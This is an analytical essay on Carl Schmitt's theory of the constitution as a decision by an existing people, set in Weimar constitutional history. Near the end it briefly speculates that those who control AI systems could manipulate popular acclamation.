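# Carl Schmitt's theory of the constitution as a people's decision, and whether AI could manufacture that decision

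## Weimar Germany and the question of who makes a constitution

Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) was a German constitutional lawyer and political theorist, and one of the best-known critics of liberalism and parliamentary government. In *Constitutional Theory* (1928; translated by Jeffrey Seitzer, Duke University Press, 2008), he argued that a constitution is valid because a people decided on it. That people must already exist as a group able to act together. It needs no prescribed procedure to express its will, because in Schmitt's view a people naturally speaks by acclamation, the yes or no of an assembled crowd. People still argue about the theory, which Schmitt wrote for the Weimar Republic, partly because he joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and partly because people with no sympathy for Nazism have kept finding uses for his argument.

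### The founding of 1918–19

Schmitt was writing under the constitution of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, which lasted from 1919 to 1933. In the autumn of 1918 the army command, expecting to lose the First World War, handed the government to civilians, and in November the monarchy collapsed. From 10 November a six-member Council of People's Delegates ran the country under the supervision of workers' and soldiers' councils, the committees that had carried the revolution. No law gave the delegates this authority, but the old civil service kept working under them. In December a national congress of the councils made clear that it regarded the delegates' rule as provisional.

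Voters then chose a National Assembly by general, equal and direct suffrage. It met on 6 February 1919 in the town of Weimar, and the councils surrendered their power to it. Four days later the Assembly passed a short law on the provisional government, which it could have changed at any time by a simple majority. The constitution proper, 181 articles long, is dated 11 August and took effect on 14 August. It also needed only a simple majority of the Assembly. There was no referendum, and the assemblies of the Länder (the member states, such as Prussia and Bavaria) did not ratify it. Two Bavarians had asked for the Länder to ratify it, but Hugo Preuß, the jurist who wrote the first draft, opposed them.

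The Assembly nevertheless named the German people as the constitution's author in the preamble. In the English text of the Constitute Project's *Germany (Prussia) 1919 Historical* (1919), the people "has given itself this Constitution", and under Article 1 sovereignty emanates from the people. Schmitt later relied heavily on this wording.

### Articles 48 and 76

Under Article 48 the President could take emergency measures to restore public security and order. He could temporarily suspend seven basic rights: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the secrecy of letters, free expression, assembly, association and property. He could also force a state government to carry out its duties under federal law. The Reichstag, the national parliament, could make him withdraw his measures. Friedrich Ebert, the Social Democrat who was the first President, used the article often up to 1923,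 against armed uprisings but also to enact budgets and economic policy. From 1930 the chancellors under his successor, Paul von Hindenburg, governed by emergency decree because the Reichstag no longer had a workable majority.

Jurists disagreed about how far these measures could go. Richard Grau held that the President could infringe the seven rights but no other provision of the constitution's text. Schmitt thought this reversed the purpose of an emergency power, since it could oblige a President to let the whole constitution fall rather than violate one of its details (pp. 80–81).

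Under Article 76, parliament could amend the constitution by legislation. Two-thirds of the Reichstag's members had to be present and two-thirds of those present had to agree, so the votes of four-ninths of its full membership could be enough in that chamber. The Reichsrat, the chamber of the Länder, also had to agree by two-thirds of the votes cast. The text exempted no subject from amendment. The Reichstag used the procedure freely, sometimes for a single occasion. In October 1922, for example, it extended Ebert's term to 30 June 1925 through a statute passed with the required majorities.

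### What authorizes a new constitution?

Under Article 78 of the imperial constitution of 1871, fourteen votes in the council of member states could block an amendment. Nobody followed this rule in 1919. If that made the Weimar Constitution illegal, the same reasoning would make other constitutions illegal too.

If a constitution is valid only when its makers followed the rules of the previous one, then the previous constitution must pass the same test, and so must the one before that. Tracing the chain back eventually leads to a constitution that came out of a revolution or a conquest, or to a first constitution with no predecessor. If that one is invalid, so are all its successors. Schmitt took this argument from the Swiss jurist Walther Burckhardt, who had dismissed the whole inquiry in 1910 as "blowing hot air" (p. 137).

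In 1920 the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest ordinary court, had already held that the revolutionary councils' illegal founding did not count against their authority. The judges reasoned that a state cannot exist without state power, and that a new power had replaced the old one. Gerhard Anschütz, the leading commentator on the Weimar Constitution, applied this reasoning to the constitution itself. Schmitt disagreed with Anschütz about most things, but he agreed that the constitution of 1919 did not need authorization under the constitution of 1871 (pp. 137–138).

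Weimar jurists disagreed about what takes the place of legal permission to make a constitution. One view was that nothing does, and that a constitution is law once it is in force and officials apply it. A believer in natural law would ask whether reason or justice supports its content. Schmitt asked who had the standing to decide on a constitution and had actually done so. His answer was God in the Middle Ages, the king under the restored monarchies after 1815, and the people in Germany after November 1918.

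For this last answer he went back to Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès, a French clergyman and pamphleteer. In 1789 the king of France had called the Estates General, an assembly of nobles, clergy and commoners. On 17 June the commoners' deputies declared themselves a National Assembly and set out to write a constitution, though they had no formal commission to do so. Sieyès justified this by distinguishing two kinds of power. A constituted power, such as a legislature or a court, exists only because a constitution grants it, and must stay within that grant. Constituent power ("constitution-making power" in Seitzer's translation) is the power to make the constitution, and it belongs to the nation. Because it comes before the constitution, no rule in the constitution can bind it. Sieyès said that the nation remains in the state of nature, and that it is enough for the nation to will something (p. 128).

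On this view, a parliament cannot remake the constitution on its own authority, because that authority comes from the constitution. But Sieyès wanted representatives, not the people, to draft the constitution and take the final vote on it, exercising constituent power for the nation. The French constitution of 1791 took effect without a popular vote. Schmitt called this part of the doctrine antidemocratic (p. 128). He kept the distinction between the two powers and looked for a way for the people to decide without representatives.

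### Legal positivism

Many German professors of public law were legal positivists, and their theory had no place for a nation in the state of nature. They held that law was whatever the competent authorities had enacted by the prescribed procedure, and that jurists should interpret it without bringing in outside moral or political standards. Paul Laband had made this method dominant under the Empire, and the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen gave it its most rigorous theory. Anschütz applied it to the Weimar Constitution article by article in a commentary that was a standard university text.

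Anschütz held that because Article 76 contained no exceptions, the legislature could change any article with the required majorities, whether it concerned the confidentiality of civil servants' personal files (Article 129) or the republic itself (Article 1). In his view, the constitution was at the legislature's disposal, not above it.

This reading of the article can be defended on democratic grounds. If two-thirds of the people's elected representatives want a change, a jurist who forbids it to protect an unwritten core is substituting his judgement for theirs. The rule is also easy to apply, because votes can be counted without lawyers having to agree on which articles are fundamental.

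Schmitt replied that if Anschütz was right, every article carried an unstated condition. Germany was a republic, and everyone enjoyed freedom of conscience, unless a two-thirds majority decided otherwise. Article 76 would then be the constitution's only real content, and everything else would be provisional (pp. 73–74). Schmitt also objected to the positivists' treatment of the preamble. Anschütz had read such passages as historical statements with no legal effect, but Schmitt found in this one the decision that gave all the other provisions their force (p. 79).

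His best example came from Prussia, where the government ruled from 1862 to 1866 without a budget approved by parliament and argued that the constitution had a gap which the king could fill. The standard textbook, by Georg Meyer and revised by Anschütz, rejected the argument but concluded that the question was not a legal one: "Public law stops here." Schmitt found it absurd that scholars of public law had nothing to say just when somebody had to settle who ruled (p. 107).

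A convinced positivist could have accepted the silent rider, since it only restates what he believes. The danger Schmitt described was also remote when he wrote. In *Carl Schmitt's Internal Critique of Liberal Constitutionalism*, Jeffrey Seitzer (1997) agrees with the historian Peter Caldwell that it was absurd to fear a tyrannical two-thirds majority in a Reichstag that could hardly put together a simple one. The fear was no longer absurd in March 1933, when the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by a two-thirds majority and allowed Hitler's cabinet to legislate without parliament. The Communist members were under arrest or in hiding at the time.

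### Schmitt's career and books up to 1932

Schmitt came from a Catholic family in Plettenberg, a small town in Westphalia. He studied law in Berlin, Munich and Strasbourg and served in the Bavarian army during the war. The left-wing risings of 1918–19 frightened him, as they did most of the middle class. According to Seitzer and Christopher Thornhill's introduction to the English edition, those months convinced him that political theorists must ask who can actually enforce an order, as well as which principles it should follow. He became a professor at Greifswald in 1921 and at Bonn in 1922. In 1928 he took a less prestigious post at the business college in Berlin to be near the government.

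*Dictatorship* (1921), a history of rule by emergency powers, distinguishes two kinds of dictator. A commissarial dictator, on the Roman model, receives power for a limited time to save the existing constitution. A sovereign dictator rules without legal limits, in the people's name, to create a new one, but he is only the people's agent and they can dismiss him. Schmitt did not mean "sovereign dictator" as an insult, and he later applied the term to the Weimar National Assembly, which no constitutional law bound until the constitution it wrote took effect in August 1919 (pp. 109–110).

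*Political Theology* (1922) opens with the claim that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, meaning an emergency so grave that normal law no longer works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains the reasoning. Legal norms can apply only where conditions are more or less normal. No legislator can foresee every emergency or list in advance what it will take to end one. Somebody therefore has to judge whether conditions are normal, and no norm can settle that question. Schmitt concluded that a legal order rests finally on a decision rather than a norm, a view known as decisionism.

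A year later, in *The Crisis of Parliamentary Democracy*, he tried to separate democracy from parliament. Democracy, he argued, requires that the will of the rulers be the will of the people, but the two never simply coincide, so someone always has to treat one as the other. Majority rule does this by counting the majority's will as everyone's. A dictatorship that claims to act for the people does it too, and Schmitt saw no reason in principle to call it less democratic.

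*The Concept of the Political* followed in 1927 and introduced the distinction between friend and enemy. Schmitt meant public enemies, not people one hates privately. A conflict of any origin, whether religious, national or economic, becomes political when it divides people into groups that would fight and kill each other over it if they had to. For Schmitt, a people exists politically as long as it can decide for itself who its friends and enemies are. Sieyès's theory of constituent power needed a nation that existed before any constitution organized it, and Schmitt could now explain what held such a nation together.

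Schmitt finished *Constitutional Theory* in December 1927, during the republic's calmest years. It is a treatise, much cooler in tone than his earlier essays. Seitzer and Thornhill find in it a limited reconciliation with liberalism, though Seitzer still reads it as a response to the weaknesses of the Weimar state. Scholars disagree about whether Schmitt wanted to strengthen the Weimar Constitution or weaken it, and his conduct in the following years supports both readings. In 1930 he wrote a legal opinion defending Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's emergency decrees as commissarial, meaning that they served to preserve the constitution. In *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932) he argued that parties hostile to the constitution should not have an equal chance to abolish it by legal means. That same year, Chancellor Franz von Papen used Article 48 to take over Prussia, whose Social Democratic ministers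 had used the Prussian police to keep extremists on both the left and the right in check. Schmitt represented the national government in the court case that followed. The judges left Papen in effective control, and the deposed ministers kept little more than the right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat and in the Prussian parliament.

### The positions since, and AI

Some democrats value the theory because it keeps the people above the institutions that act for them; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Andreas Kalyvas and Joel Colón-Ríos among those who have taken it up. Defenders of one-party and one-man rule have used it to justify treating the party or the leader as the bearer of the people's will. Liberal critics reply that without a procedure, nobody can distinguish the people's will from that of whoever claims to speak for them, and *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional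 Guardianship* finds anti-democratic implications in Schmitt's idea of popular sovereignty. Schmitt himself conceded that the will of an unorganized people is easy to misread or falsify (p. 131). Falsifying it in his day took a party, a press and a crowd. AI systems can now write, speak and argue with very large numbers of people at once, at little cost, and whoever controls them might be able to influence the people's sense of belonging together as well as whether they say yes or no.

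## Schmitt's thesis: a constitution is a decision by a people that already exists

Schmitt thought other jurists misread Article 76 because they used the word "constitution" for several different things. He therefore opened his book by distinguishing four concepts of a constitution, which he called absolute, relative, ideal and positive. He adopted the positive concept, and his conclusions about Weimar depend on it.

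### The four concepts

In the absolute sense, a constitution is a unified whole of one of two kinds. The first is the actual condition of a state, meaning who rules, who obeys and who has the last word when interests conflict. Schmitt found this idea in Aristotle and Isocrates, and compared such a constitution to a choral song that stays the same when the singers change (p. 60). The second, which was Kelsen's view, is a closed system of norms in which every law derives its validity from one highest norm.

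In the relative sense, which Anschütz's reading of Article 76 assumed, a constitution is a collection of separate provisions rather than a whole. They are the provisions that appear in the document and are harder to change than ordinary statutes. One guarantees that universities will keep their theological faculties (Article 149). Schmitt pointed out that such details got in because parties in the 1919 majority wanted them, and that those parties could just as well have added a ten-year rent freeze (p. 67).

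An ideal concept of the constitution counts something as a constitution only if it has the right content. Under Article 16 of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man (1789), a society without guaranteed rights and separated powers has no constitution. A Marxist would call a constitution that protects private property a façade for capitalist dictatorship. Schmitt concluded that there are as many ideal concepts as political convictions (p. 90).

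Schmitt's own concept is the positive one, in which a constitution is a conscious decision by a political unity (a group that exists as a single political actor) about the type and form of its own existence. The bearer of constituent power makes this decision on the group's behalf. Schmitt called the individual provisions of the text "constitutional laws". They are valid because of the decision, and a legislature can amend them.

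Schmitt defined the constitution as a decision because he saw problems with the other concepts. The relative concept gave him no way to rank the choice of a republic above a civil servant's right to see his personnel file, and an ideal concept would have tied him to one party's programme. He wanted the constitution to be a unity, but he thought it a "crude fiction" to find a logical system in 181 articles that rival parties had bargained over (p. 65). If the constitution were the same thing as the actual condition of the state, a new constitution would make a new state, as Aristotle concluded. Schmitt held that a people can change even the fundamentals of its constitution and still be the same state (p. 75), so he had to distinguish the two.

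Schmitt's line that the constitution is the state's "soul" belongs to the absolute concept of the constitution, and he announces later that he will use the word "constitution" only in the positive sense (p. 96). Meierhenrich overlooks this in *The Soul of the State* when he treats the line as a summary of the whole theory. He argues that constitutions were for Schmitt "structures of feeling", a phrase from the literary theorist Raymond Williams, and that they work only where citizens share a sense of belonging. Meierhenrich is more convincing when he stresses that Schmitt looked for the basis of a constitution in something that exists outside the text.

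### From norms to a will, and from a will to a people

Schmitt's argument for the positive concept begins with the question of why any norm is valid. He allowed two answers, that the norm is correct or that someone laid it down (p. 64). Jurists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries could give the first answer because they believed that reason supported private property and personal freedom. They could derive a legal order from such principles without asking who had enacted it. Kelsen did not share this belief. For him only enacted law counted, yet he still rested the whole legal order on a highest norm. Schmitt thought these positions were inconsistent and wrote that "a norm never establishes itself." If the highest norm is valid neither because of its content nor because someone willed it, Kelsen could say only that it is valid because it is valid.

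Kelsen answered that no one enacts the basic norm. Jurists presuppose it whenever they treat a tax demand as law and a robber's demand as a threat. This position is coherent, and the charge of circularity does not refute it. To explain why jurists should presuppose one constitution rather than a rival, Kelsen pointed to whether people by and large obey it. He therefore also relied on a fact about power, but as a condition of the constitution's validity, whereas Schmitt treated such a fact as the basis of that validity.

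Another objection to Schmitt's theory of sovereignty, made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the law itself can settle who decides. Legal systems contain rules of competence, which name the person or body entitled to apply the other rules. These rules explain most of what officials do, but they cannot explain the authority of whoever wrote the first of them, which is the case Schmitt cared about.

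If a constitution cannot rest on norms, it must rest on a will. Schmitt used "will" to mean an actually existing power from which a command comes (p. 64), not a wish or an opinion. A will must also belong to somebody. A king easily meets this condition because his dynasty exists before he issues a constitution. The king of Prussia, for example, decided on a constitutional monarchy in 1850. Schmitt thought an organized minority, such as the leading families of an ancient or medieval aristocracy, could also hold constituent power, though a mere electoral minority could not (pp. 129–130).

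This step is harder for a people, which must be able to act before any constitution has organized it. Schmitt therefore rejected the idea that a constitution is a social contract, an agreement by which separate individuals first become a political community. His example was the Massachusetts constitution, which John Adams drafted and whose preamble describes a compact between the whole people and each citizen. Schmitt put an exclamation mark after "the entirety of the people", because a party to a contract has to exist before it can sign (p. 113).

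Schmitt preferred France to America as a model. The Americans founded new states and gave them constitutions at about the same time, so it was easy to confuse founding a state with giving it a constitution. France was already a state in 1789 and remained one afterwards, but its form changed. Schmitt also preferred Sieyès's word "nation" to "people". People may share a language or a culture without being a political actor, whereas a nation is conscious of being distinct and wants to exist politically (p. 127). His critics have questioned ever since whether any people has this unity before someone acts in its name.

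Schmitt concludes that a constitution is "given to a concrete political unity" (p. 76), which decides how it will exist from then on. The constitution does not establish itself or create the people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the reasoning, a people that did not yet exist could not give itself a constitution, and a constitution that the people had not given itself would not be democratic. This argument is conditional, since it concerns what a democratic constitution requires and would hold even if no constitution had ever met that requirement.

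### What the Germans decided

Schmitt found five fundamental decisions in the Weimar Constitution (pp. 77–78):

- for democracy, in the preamble and in the clause that state authority derives from the people;
- for a republic and against the monarchy;
- for keeping the Länder, and so for a federal structure;
- for parliamentary legislation and government;
- for the Rechtsstaat, a state bound by law, with basic rights and separated powers.

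Schmitt regarded a sentence like "The German Reich is a republic" as something more than a law, because the rest of the Weimar Constitution presupposed it.

There was no referendum on these decisions, but Schmitt said that the Germans rejected the monarchy in November 1918, and that this already meant a republic. The rejection left open whether the republic would be liberal or run by councils (p. 132). Delegates then wrote the text, and in Schmitt's view the people consented to it by electing them (p. 133). This account relies heavily on one election. Social Democratic and Catholic Centre Party voters wanted different constitutions, and the ballot in January 1919 included no question about the Länder.

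Schmitt also gave no test for telling a decision from a detail. He relied on knowing what had to be decided in 1919: monarchy or republic, parliament or councils. This works for the republic but less well for federalism. He says that parliament cannot use Article 76 simply to eliminate Bavaria (p. 152), but also that it may abolish a Land against its will if the purpose is to redraw the map of the Länder and not to end federalism (p. 406). The two statements are compatible, but applying them requires someone to judge parliament's purpose.

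### What a two-thirds majority cannot do

In practice, Schmitt's thesis matters most for constitutional amendment. Suppose two-thirds of the Reichstag vote to turn Germany into a soviet republic, with councils in place of a parliament elected by everyone, and the Reichsrat agrees. On Anschütz's reading of Article 76, Germany would lawfully become a soviet republic, but Schmitt holds that the vote cannot have this effect (p. 79). The deputies have the power to amend only because the people decided for parliamentary democracy, and they would be using that power to abolish the people's decision. For Schmitt, amending a constitution means replacing, adding or deleting provisions while preserving the constitution's identity (p. 150).

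Schmitt thought that even in England, where there was no special amendment procedure and jurists called Parliament all-powerful, a parliamentary majority could not make the country a soviet state. Only "the direct, conscious will of the entire English people" could (p. 80). He also thought the Reichstag could not use Article 76 to bring back the Hohenzollerns, or to lower that article's own two-thirds requirement to a simple majority.

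These limits bind parliament but not the people, who could choose a soviet republic at any time. They could even bring back a monarch by a special act, though Schmitt added that such a monarch would rule on the people's authority rather than by dynastic right (p. 151).

As Göztepe (2015) observes, the positive concept therefore implies that some provisions are unamendable, even though the Weimar Constitution named none. Schmitt cited two precedents in support. A French law of 1884 barred any proposal to revise the republican form of government, and paragraph 112 of the Norwegian constitution of 1814 barred amendments that contradicted its principles. In his view, these clauses only confirmed a limit that would have existed without them (pp. 152–153). A positivist could conclude instead that drafters who want a limit write it down, which the Weimar drafters had not done. The precedents are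 consistent with both readings, so Schmitt's case depends on his claim about where the amending power comes from. He also cited an American lawyer, William L. Marbury, who had argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that the power to amend a constitution does not include the power to destroy it. Marbury hoped that the Supreme Court would strike down Prohibition on this ground. The Court let the amendment stand, but Schmitt predicted that the idea would eventually prove its worth, as it did after 1945.

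### Constituent power does not run out

The people can overturn their own decision because they keep constituent power after using it. In Schmitt's words, the political will "remains alongside and above the constitution" (p. 126). No one can transfer constituent power. Schmitt therefore distinguished between two kinds of revolution. In France in 1848, 1851 and 1870, the constitution fell but the people remained the bearer of constituent power. In Russia in 1917, a new bearer also replaced the tsar, and Schmitt called this the annihilation of a constitution.

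In 1793 the Jacobins used this distinction to argue that a free people need not pay a tyrant's debts, and at the Genoa conference of 1922 the Soviet government cited them as a precedent for not paying the tsar's. Schmitt thought a consistent democrat should say the opposite. If every real state rests on the will of its people, spoken or silent, then the old state did too, and its obligations carry over (p. 143).

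Constituent power is also different from voting. Under Article 73, German voters could pass a law by referendum, but the constitution gave them that power, and the Reichstag could repeal their law by a simple majority (p. 146). The same citizens are above the constitution when they exercise constituent power and under it when they vote. No legal form marks the difference, because no rule can prescribe how constituent power must act. Schmitt said that the people's will to make a constitution shows itself only in the act (p. 131), and that the natural form of this act is acclamation.

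### Emergencies, oaths and treason

Schmitt applied the same distinction to the rest of constitutional law. In his dispute with Grau over Article 48, he argued that the President could override constitutional laws but could not suspend the constitution itself, because nobody can temporarily suspend a people's form of existence. He also held that statutes could severely restrict basic rights, but that a statute abolishing one altogether would violate the constitution (p. 81).

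Article 176 required officials to swear an oath to the constitution. If the constitution were only what two-thirds of the Reichstag had most recently left in place, they would be promising in advance to accept any result of the amendment procedure. Schmitt thought such a blanket oath immoral. "One cannot swear an oath to an amendment procedure," he wrote (p. 81). In his view, officials swore to the fundamental decisions.

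Schmitt's best evidence for distinguishing the constitution from constitutional laws came from criminal law. Paragraph 81 of the German criminal code made it high treason to try to change the constitution by force, but no one thought that this covered every article. Karl Binding, a leading criminal lawyer, observed that high treason is older than any constitutional document, and the Reichsgericht held that only provisions forming the basis of the state's political life could be the object of the crime (p. 165). So jurists who had no stake in Schmitt's theory were already drawing his distinction. This shows that the distinction is usable, but not that it limits Article 76, since judges may read "constitution" narrowly in a criminal statute and broadly in an amendment clause.

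The Reichstag's practice was harder to reconcile with Schmitt's theory. When the Reichstag extended Ebert's term, it made a single exception to the constitutional rule without changing the rule, so Schmitt did not count the extension as an amendment. He argued that whoever can set a norm aside for one case is acting as a sovereign, and he called such statutes "apocryphal acts of sovereignty" (p. 155). He would tolerate them as long as the Reichstag did not abuse the method.

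### Decisions that the Assembly put off

Some provisions of the Weimar Constitution contained no decision. In an ordinary compromise, each side gives something up and they agree on a rule. Schmitt noticed that the Weimar parties had sometimes agreed only on wording that let every side claim it had won. He called this a dilatory formal compromise, in which the parties postpone the decision and write down a formula that hides the postponement (pp. 84–85).

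Schools were the standard example. Liberals and Social Democrats wanted children of all denominations to attend the same schools, while the Catholic Centre wanted denominational schools. The first paragraph of Article 146 made the common school the rule, but the second gave weight to parents' wishes, which in practice meant denominational schools. Article 144 put schools under state supervision and did not mention the churches. But Article 149 made religious instruction a regular subject, to be taught according to the principles of the religious community concerned.

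In the autumn of 1927, eight years later, Germany still had no school law to carry out Article 146. Eminent jurists and the Prussian government were attacking the national government's draft as unconstitutional, and each side could quote the article in good faith. Schmitt thought they were wasting their time. Lawyers look for the intention behind a provision, but here the Assembly had intended only to postpone the decision. Somebody would have to make a political choice when the school law was passed (p. 87). For the same reason he was wary of giving such disputes to a constitutional court, because the judges would be making the decision that the Assembly had avoided (p. 164).

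Schmitt thought an assembly could postpone secondary questions, and the Assembly could hardly have finished its work in the summer of 1919 without doing so. But if an assembly avoids a fundamental question, he thought, the decision is made elsewhere. In 1875 the French National Assembly wrote constitutional laws that left room for a king to return. Two years later President MacMahon, who opposed the republicans, dissolved the lower house, and the voters elected a republican majority. In Schmitt's view that settled the matter for the republic so firmly that French presidents could no longer use their power of dissolution, although they still had it in law (pp. 82–83).

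A radical socialist could reply that Weimar had postponed its fundamental question too, since the constitution both guaranteed private property and promised social reform. Schmitt answered that the alternative in 1919 had been a soviet constitution, which even the Social Democrats had rejected, so the Germans had decided for the existing social order (pp. 83–84). His answer is weaker than it looks, because he says himself that postponing a decision usually leaves things as they were (p. 86), yet he counts that outcome as a decision in the case of property and as the lack of one in the case of schools. The Social Democrats' open rejection of the soviet model does distinguish the two cases, but Schmitt's theory requires a decision by the people, and a party's position is not enough to show one.

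### Legitimacy and tacit consent

Schmitt held that a constitution is legitimate, even without permission from the previous one, when people acknowledge the power and authority of whoever decided on it (p. 136). A constitution that a king issues is therefore legitimate only where people believe in the authority of kings, and the Weimar Constitution only where they believe in the authority of the people. Schmitt regarded these dynastic and democratic kinds of legitimacy as historical facts, and he did not argue that one of them was right.

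Democratic legitimacy, then, depends on the people's will, which Schmitt thought could be expressed without a majority vote by secret ballot. Such votes were customary in modern democracies, but the people can also consent tacitly, and he thought tacit consent "easy to perceive" (p. 139). They need only take part in the public life that a constitution provides for, most obviously by voting in an election. He borrowed the point from the legal theorist Ernst Rudolf Bierling, who had argued that when Germans voted for the Reichstag in 1867 they recognized the constitution it belonged to. In quiet times even voting is unnecessary, since the absence of visible opposition counts as continuing consent (p. 132).

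By Schmitt's standard, the German Communists consented to parliamentary democracy when they took part in the Reichstag election of June 1920. Yet they had boycotted the election of January 1919 and had not changed their minds about it since. People vote under constitutions they dislike because it is the only way to get anything done, and they keep quiet for many reasons, including fear. Schmitt accepted that "the most diverse constitutions" would meet his standard (p. 139). He even applied it to the Empire of 1871, whose member states were mostly monarchies, on the ground that the Germans had acclaimed the war of 1870 and the founding of the Empire (p. 143). Bismarck's constitution and the Weimar Constitution both meet the standard, so it is little help in distinguishing a democratic founding from any other.

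Schmitt refused to give a moral argument for why the will of a people deserves respect. He wrote that a political unity has a right to exist because it exists, not because any norms are right or useful. "What exists as political power has value because it exists" (p. 76). He quoted Spinoza's idea that every being strives to persevere in its own existence, and he compared the state to a living person, who does not have to justify being alive (p. 138).

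The comparison has some force, since we do not ask Norway to prove that it deserves to be a country. But a people is not alive in the way a person is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a political community can end while all its members live on, so its self-preservation is not simply theirs. Schmitt also shifts from saying that the political unity, meaning the people, has value to saying in the next sentence that political power does. He did not think he was changing the subject, because he held that "the state and state authority are the same" (p. 138). A government that has just seized power could use that equation to claim for itself the value he had attributed to the people.

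## Sameness, identity and representation: what makes a people one

In Schmitt's general account, the distinction between friend and enemy holds a people together. *Constitutional Theory* adds a more specific account for democracies, in which citizens are politically equal because they are alike in some respect that matters to them. Schmitt called this likeness homogeneity and built his definition of democracy on it.

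### Equality among citizens

Schmitt thought that no state could rest on the equality of all human beings (p. 257), which is where many democrats start. Everyone is human, so being human cannot determine who may vote in Germany or distinguish a creditor from a debtor. In his view, political equality has value only because some people lack it. He granted that an appeal to common humanity can soften injustices, and he assigned the idea to liberalism, where it supports basic rights.

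Schmitt found support in constitutional texts. Article 109 of the Weimar Constitution made "all Germans" equal before the law, and the Swiss and Japanese constitutions had similar wording. The French Declaration of 1789 begins with the freedom and equality of all men, but its articles on political rights refer to citizens (pp. 258–259). Foreigners in a democracy could own property and go to court, but he considered these liberal rights with no bearing on who rules.

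This shows that democracies reserve political rights for their members, which few liberals would dispute. Schmitt wanted to show that the members share something besides membership. He argued that equal votes and equal access to office follow from an equality that citizens already have. Otherwise, he thought, the law would only be treating people as if they were equal, and democracy would be a fiction (p. 259). But equal treatment can be a decision to disregard differences. Judges treat rich and poor litigants alike without supposing that they are alike, and nobody calls that a fiction. Schmitt came close to this idea when he discussed writers who hoped that democratic institutions would educate people into equality, but he took those writers' popularity as a sign that people no longer understood democracy.

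Schmitt also argued, in his 1926 preface to the second edition of *The Crisis of Parliamentary Democracy*, that political equality becomes worthless if people have it merely because they are human. In his view, the real inequalities then move to another sphere, such as the economy, which comes to dominate politics (pp. 12–13). He thought this explained why business had so much power over the state. But rich people have also had great political influence in nationally uniform states, so sameness is not an obvious cure.

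### Virtue, faith, nation and class

Citizens can have different things in common, and Schmitt went through the main cases. For the Greeks, it was physical and moral likeness, especially civic virtue. Aristotle held that equality is just only among equals, and the citizens who took turns ruling in his best state were free Greeks, not slaves or barbarians. Montesquieu later defined republican virtue as love of the republic. The Jacobins concluded that their opponents, who in their view had no virtue, were not patriots and stood outside the law (p. 260).

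Religious belief served the same purpose among the Levellers, a radical movement of the English Civil War. In October 1647 they proposed freedom of conscience, equality before the law and a parliament dependent on the people. Schmitt argued that they meant these rights only for fellow believers, noting that their leader John Lilburne wanted the consent of "the well-affected people" (p. 261). In Puritan Massachusetts, only church members could be freemen. Schmitt generalized from this to the American colonies, saying that freedom of conscience there applied only to the like-minded. He left out Roger Williams, who founded a settlement at Providence after Massachusetts banished him. Men there could take part in government without belonging to a church.

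Since the French Revolution, the usual substance had been nationality. Schmitt attributed the political consciousness that makes a people a nation mainly to a shared history and the will to share it, and he thought a revolution or a victorious war could unite people who spoke different languages (p. 262). The Bolsheviks were trying to replace nationality with class, and Article 20 of their 1918 constitution gave foreign workers living in Russia the political rights of citizens. Schmitt thought class could not serve as that substance as long as it was only an economic category. But if a class organized itself to fight and took over the state, it would become the people of that state (pp. 263–264).

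Ewa Atanassow does not think people are born with this sameness. In her chapter of *Is Carl Schmitt Still Relevant to Contemporary Public Law?* by Kumm, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), she reads the differences between peoples in Schmitt as cultural constructs, which matter because leaders can mobilize people around them. The passage on wars and revolutions supports her reading, but other passages fit it less well. Schmitt put common race first in a list of things that can define a people (p. 258), though he made little of it until after 1933. In the German text of the 1926 preface (*Die geistesgeschichtliche Lage des heutigen Parlamentarismus*), he also agreed with the sociologist Alfred Weber that unanimity either exists "naturhaft", as a fact of nature, or does not exist at all. He seems not to have settled the matter, and his theory of constituent power did not require him to, since a people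 can act together whatever the origin of its unity.

The claim that democracy needs homogeneity is harder to assess, because its meaning depends on how homogeneity is defined. If it means one language or one faith, Switzerland is a counterexample. Its citizens spoke several languages, and its Protestants and Catholics had fought a civil war in 1847. Schmitt could reply, correctly, that the Swiss had a common history and wanted to stay together. But if wanting to stay together is enough, a democracy need not make its citizens alike in any other way, and the measures Schmitt went on to describe lose their justification.

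### The exchange of 1923

Under the principle that each nation should have a state and each state one nation, a state with several nations is abnormal and a danger to peace. Schmitt described peaceful and violent ways that governments respond (p. 262). They can peacefully let the nations separate or wait for the minority to assimilate. He also counted the minority treaties that followed the First World War as peaceful, because they protected individuals' freedom, property and language but gave minorities no political rights as nations. The other method was "quicker and more violent", and consisted of the foreign population's suppression, expulsion "and other radical means".

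His main example was the agreement Greece and Turkey signed at Lausanne on 30 January 1923, after Turkey had defeated a Greek invasion. Article 1 of the *Convention Concerning the Exchange of Greek and Turkish Populations* (1923, Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs website) required Orthodox Christians in Turkey to move to Greece and Muslims in Greece to move to Turkey. None could return without the government's permission. The Greeks of Constantinople and the Muslims of Western Thrace could stay. Bruce Clark estimates in *Language, Religion and the Treaty of Lausanne* that about a million Christians had already fled Turkey. Another 200,000 now had to follow them, and nearly 400,000 Muslims moved to Turkey. Schmitt noted that the two governments acted "without regard for the will of the persons affected" (p. 262).

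Schmitt presented the exchange as a way of securing national homogeneity and wrote of a "Greek population" and a "Turkish population", but the negotiators had sorted people by religion. According to Clark, at least 100,000 of the Christians sent to Greece spoke only or mainly Turkish, and tens of thousands of the Muslims sent to Turkey spoke only or mainly Greek. No official asked them which nation they felt they belonged to, although Schmitt's concept of a nation depends on political consciousness. Both governments expected the newcomers to assimilate, since they had nowhere else to go, and within a generation or two most families had taken up the national language. The exchange gave each state a religiously uniform population, which the state then made into a nation, rather than restoring a national sameness that already existed.

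Schmitt wrote that in a democracy "all members of the state are equal" and that democratic equality leaves out only non-members (p. 258). But the people expelled in 1923 were members. The convention refers to them as Turkish and Greek nationals, and under Article 7 they lost that nationality only when they arrived in the other country. To treat their removal as a way of securing democracy, Schmitt had to assume that someone can be a citizen without belonging to the people, and he never said who decides which citizens these are.

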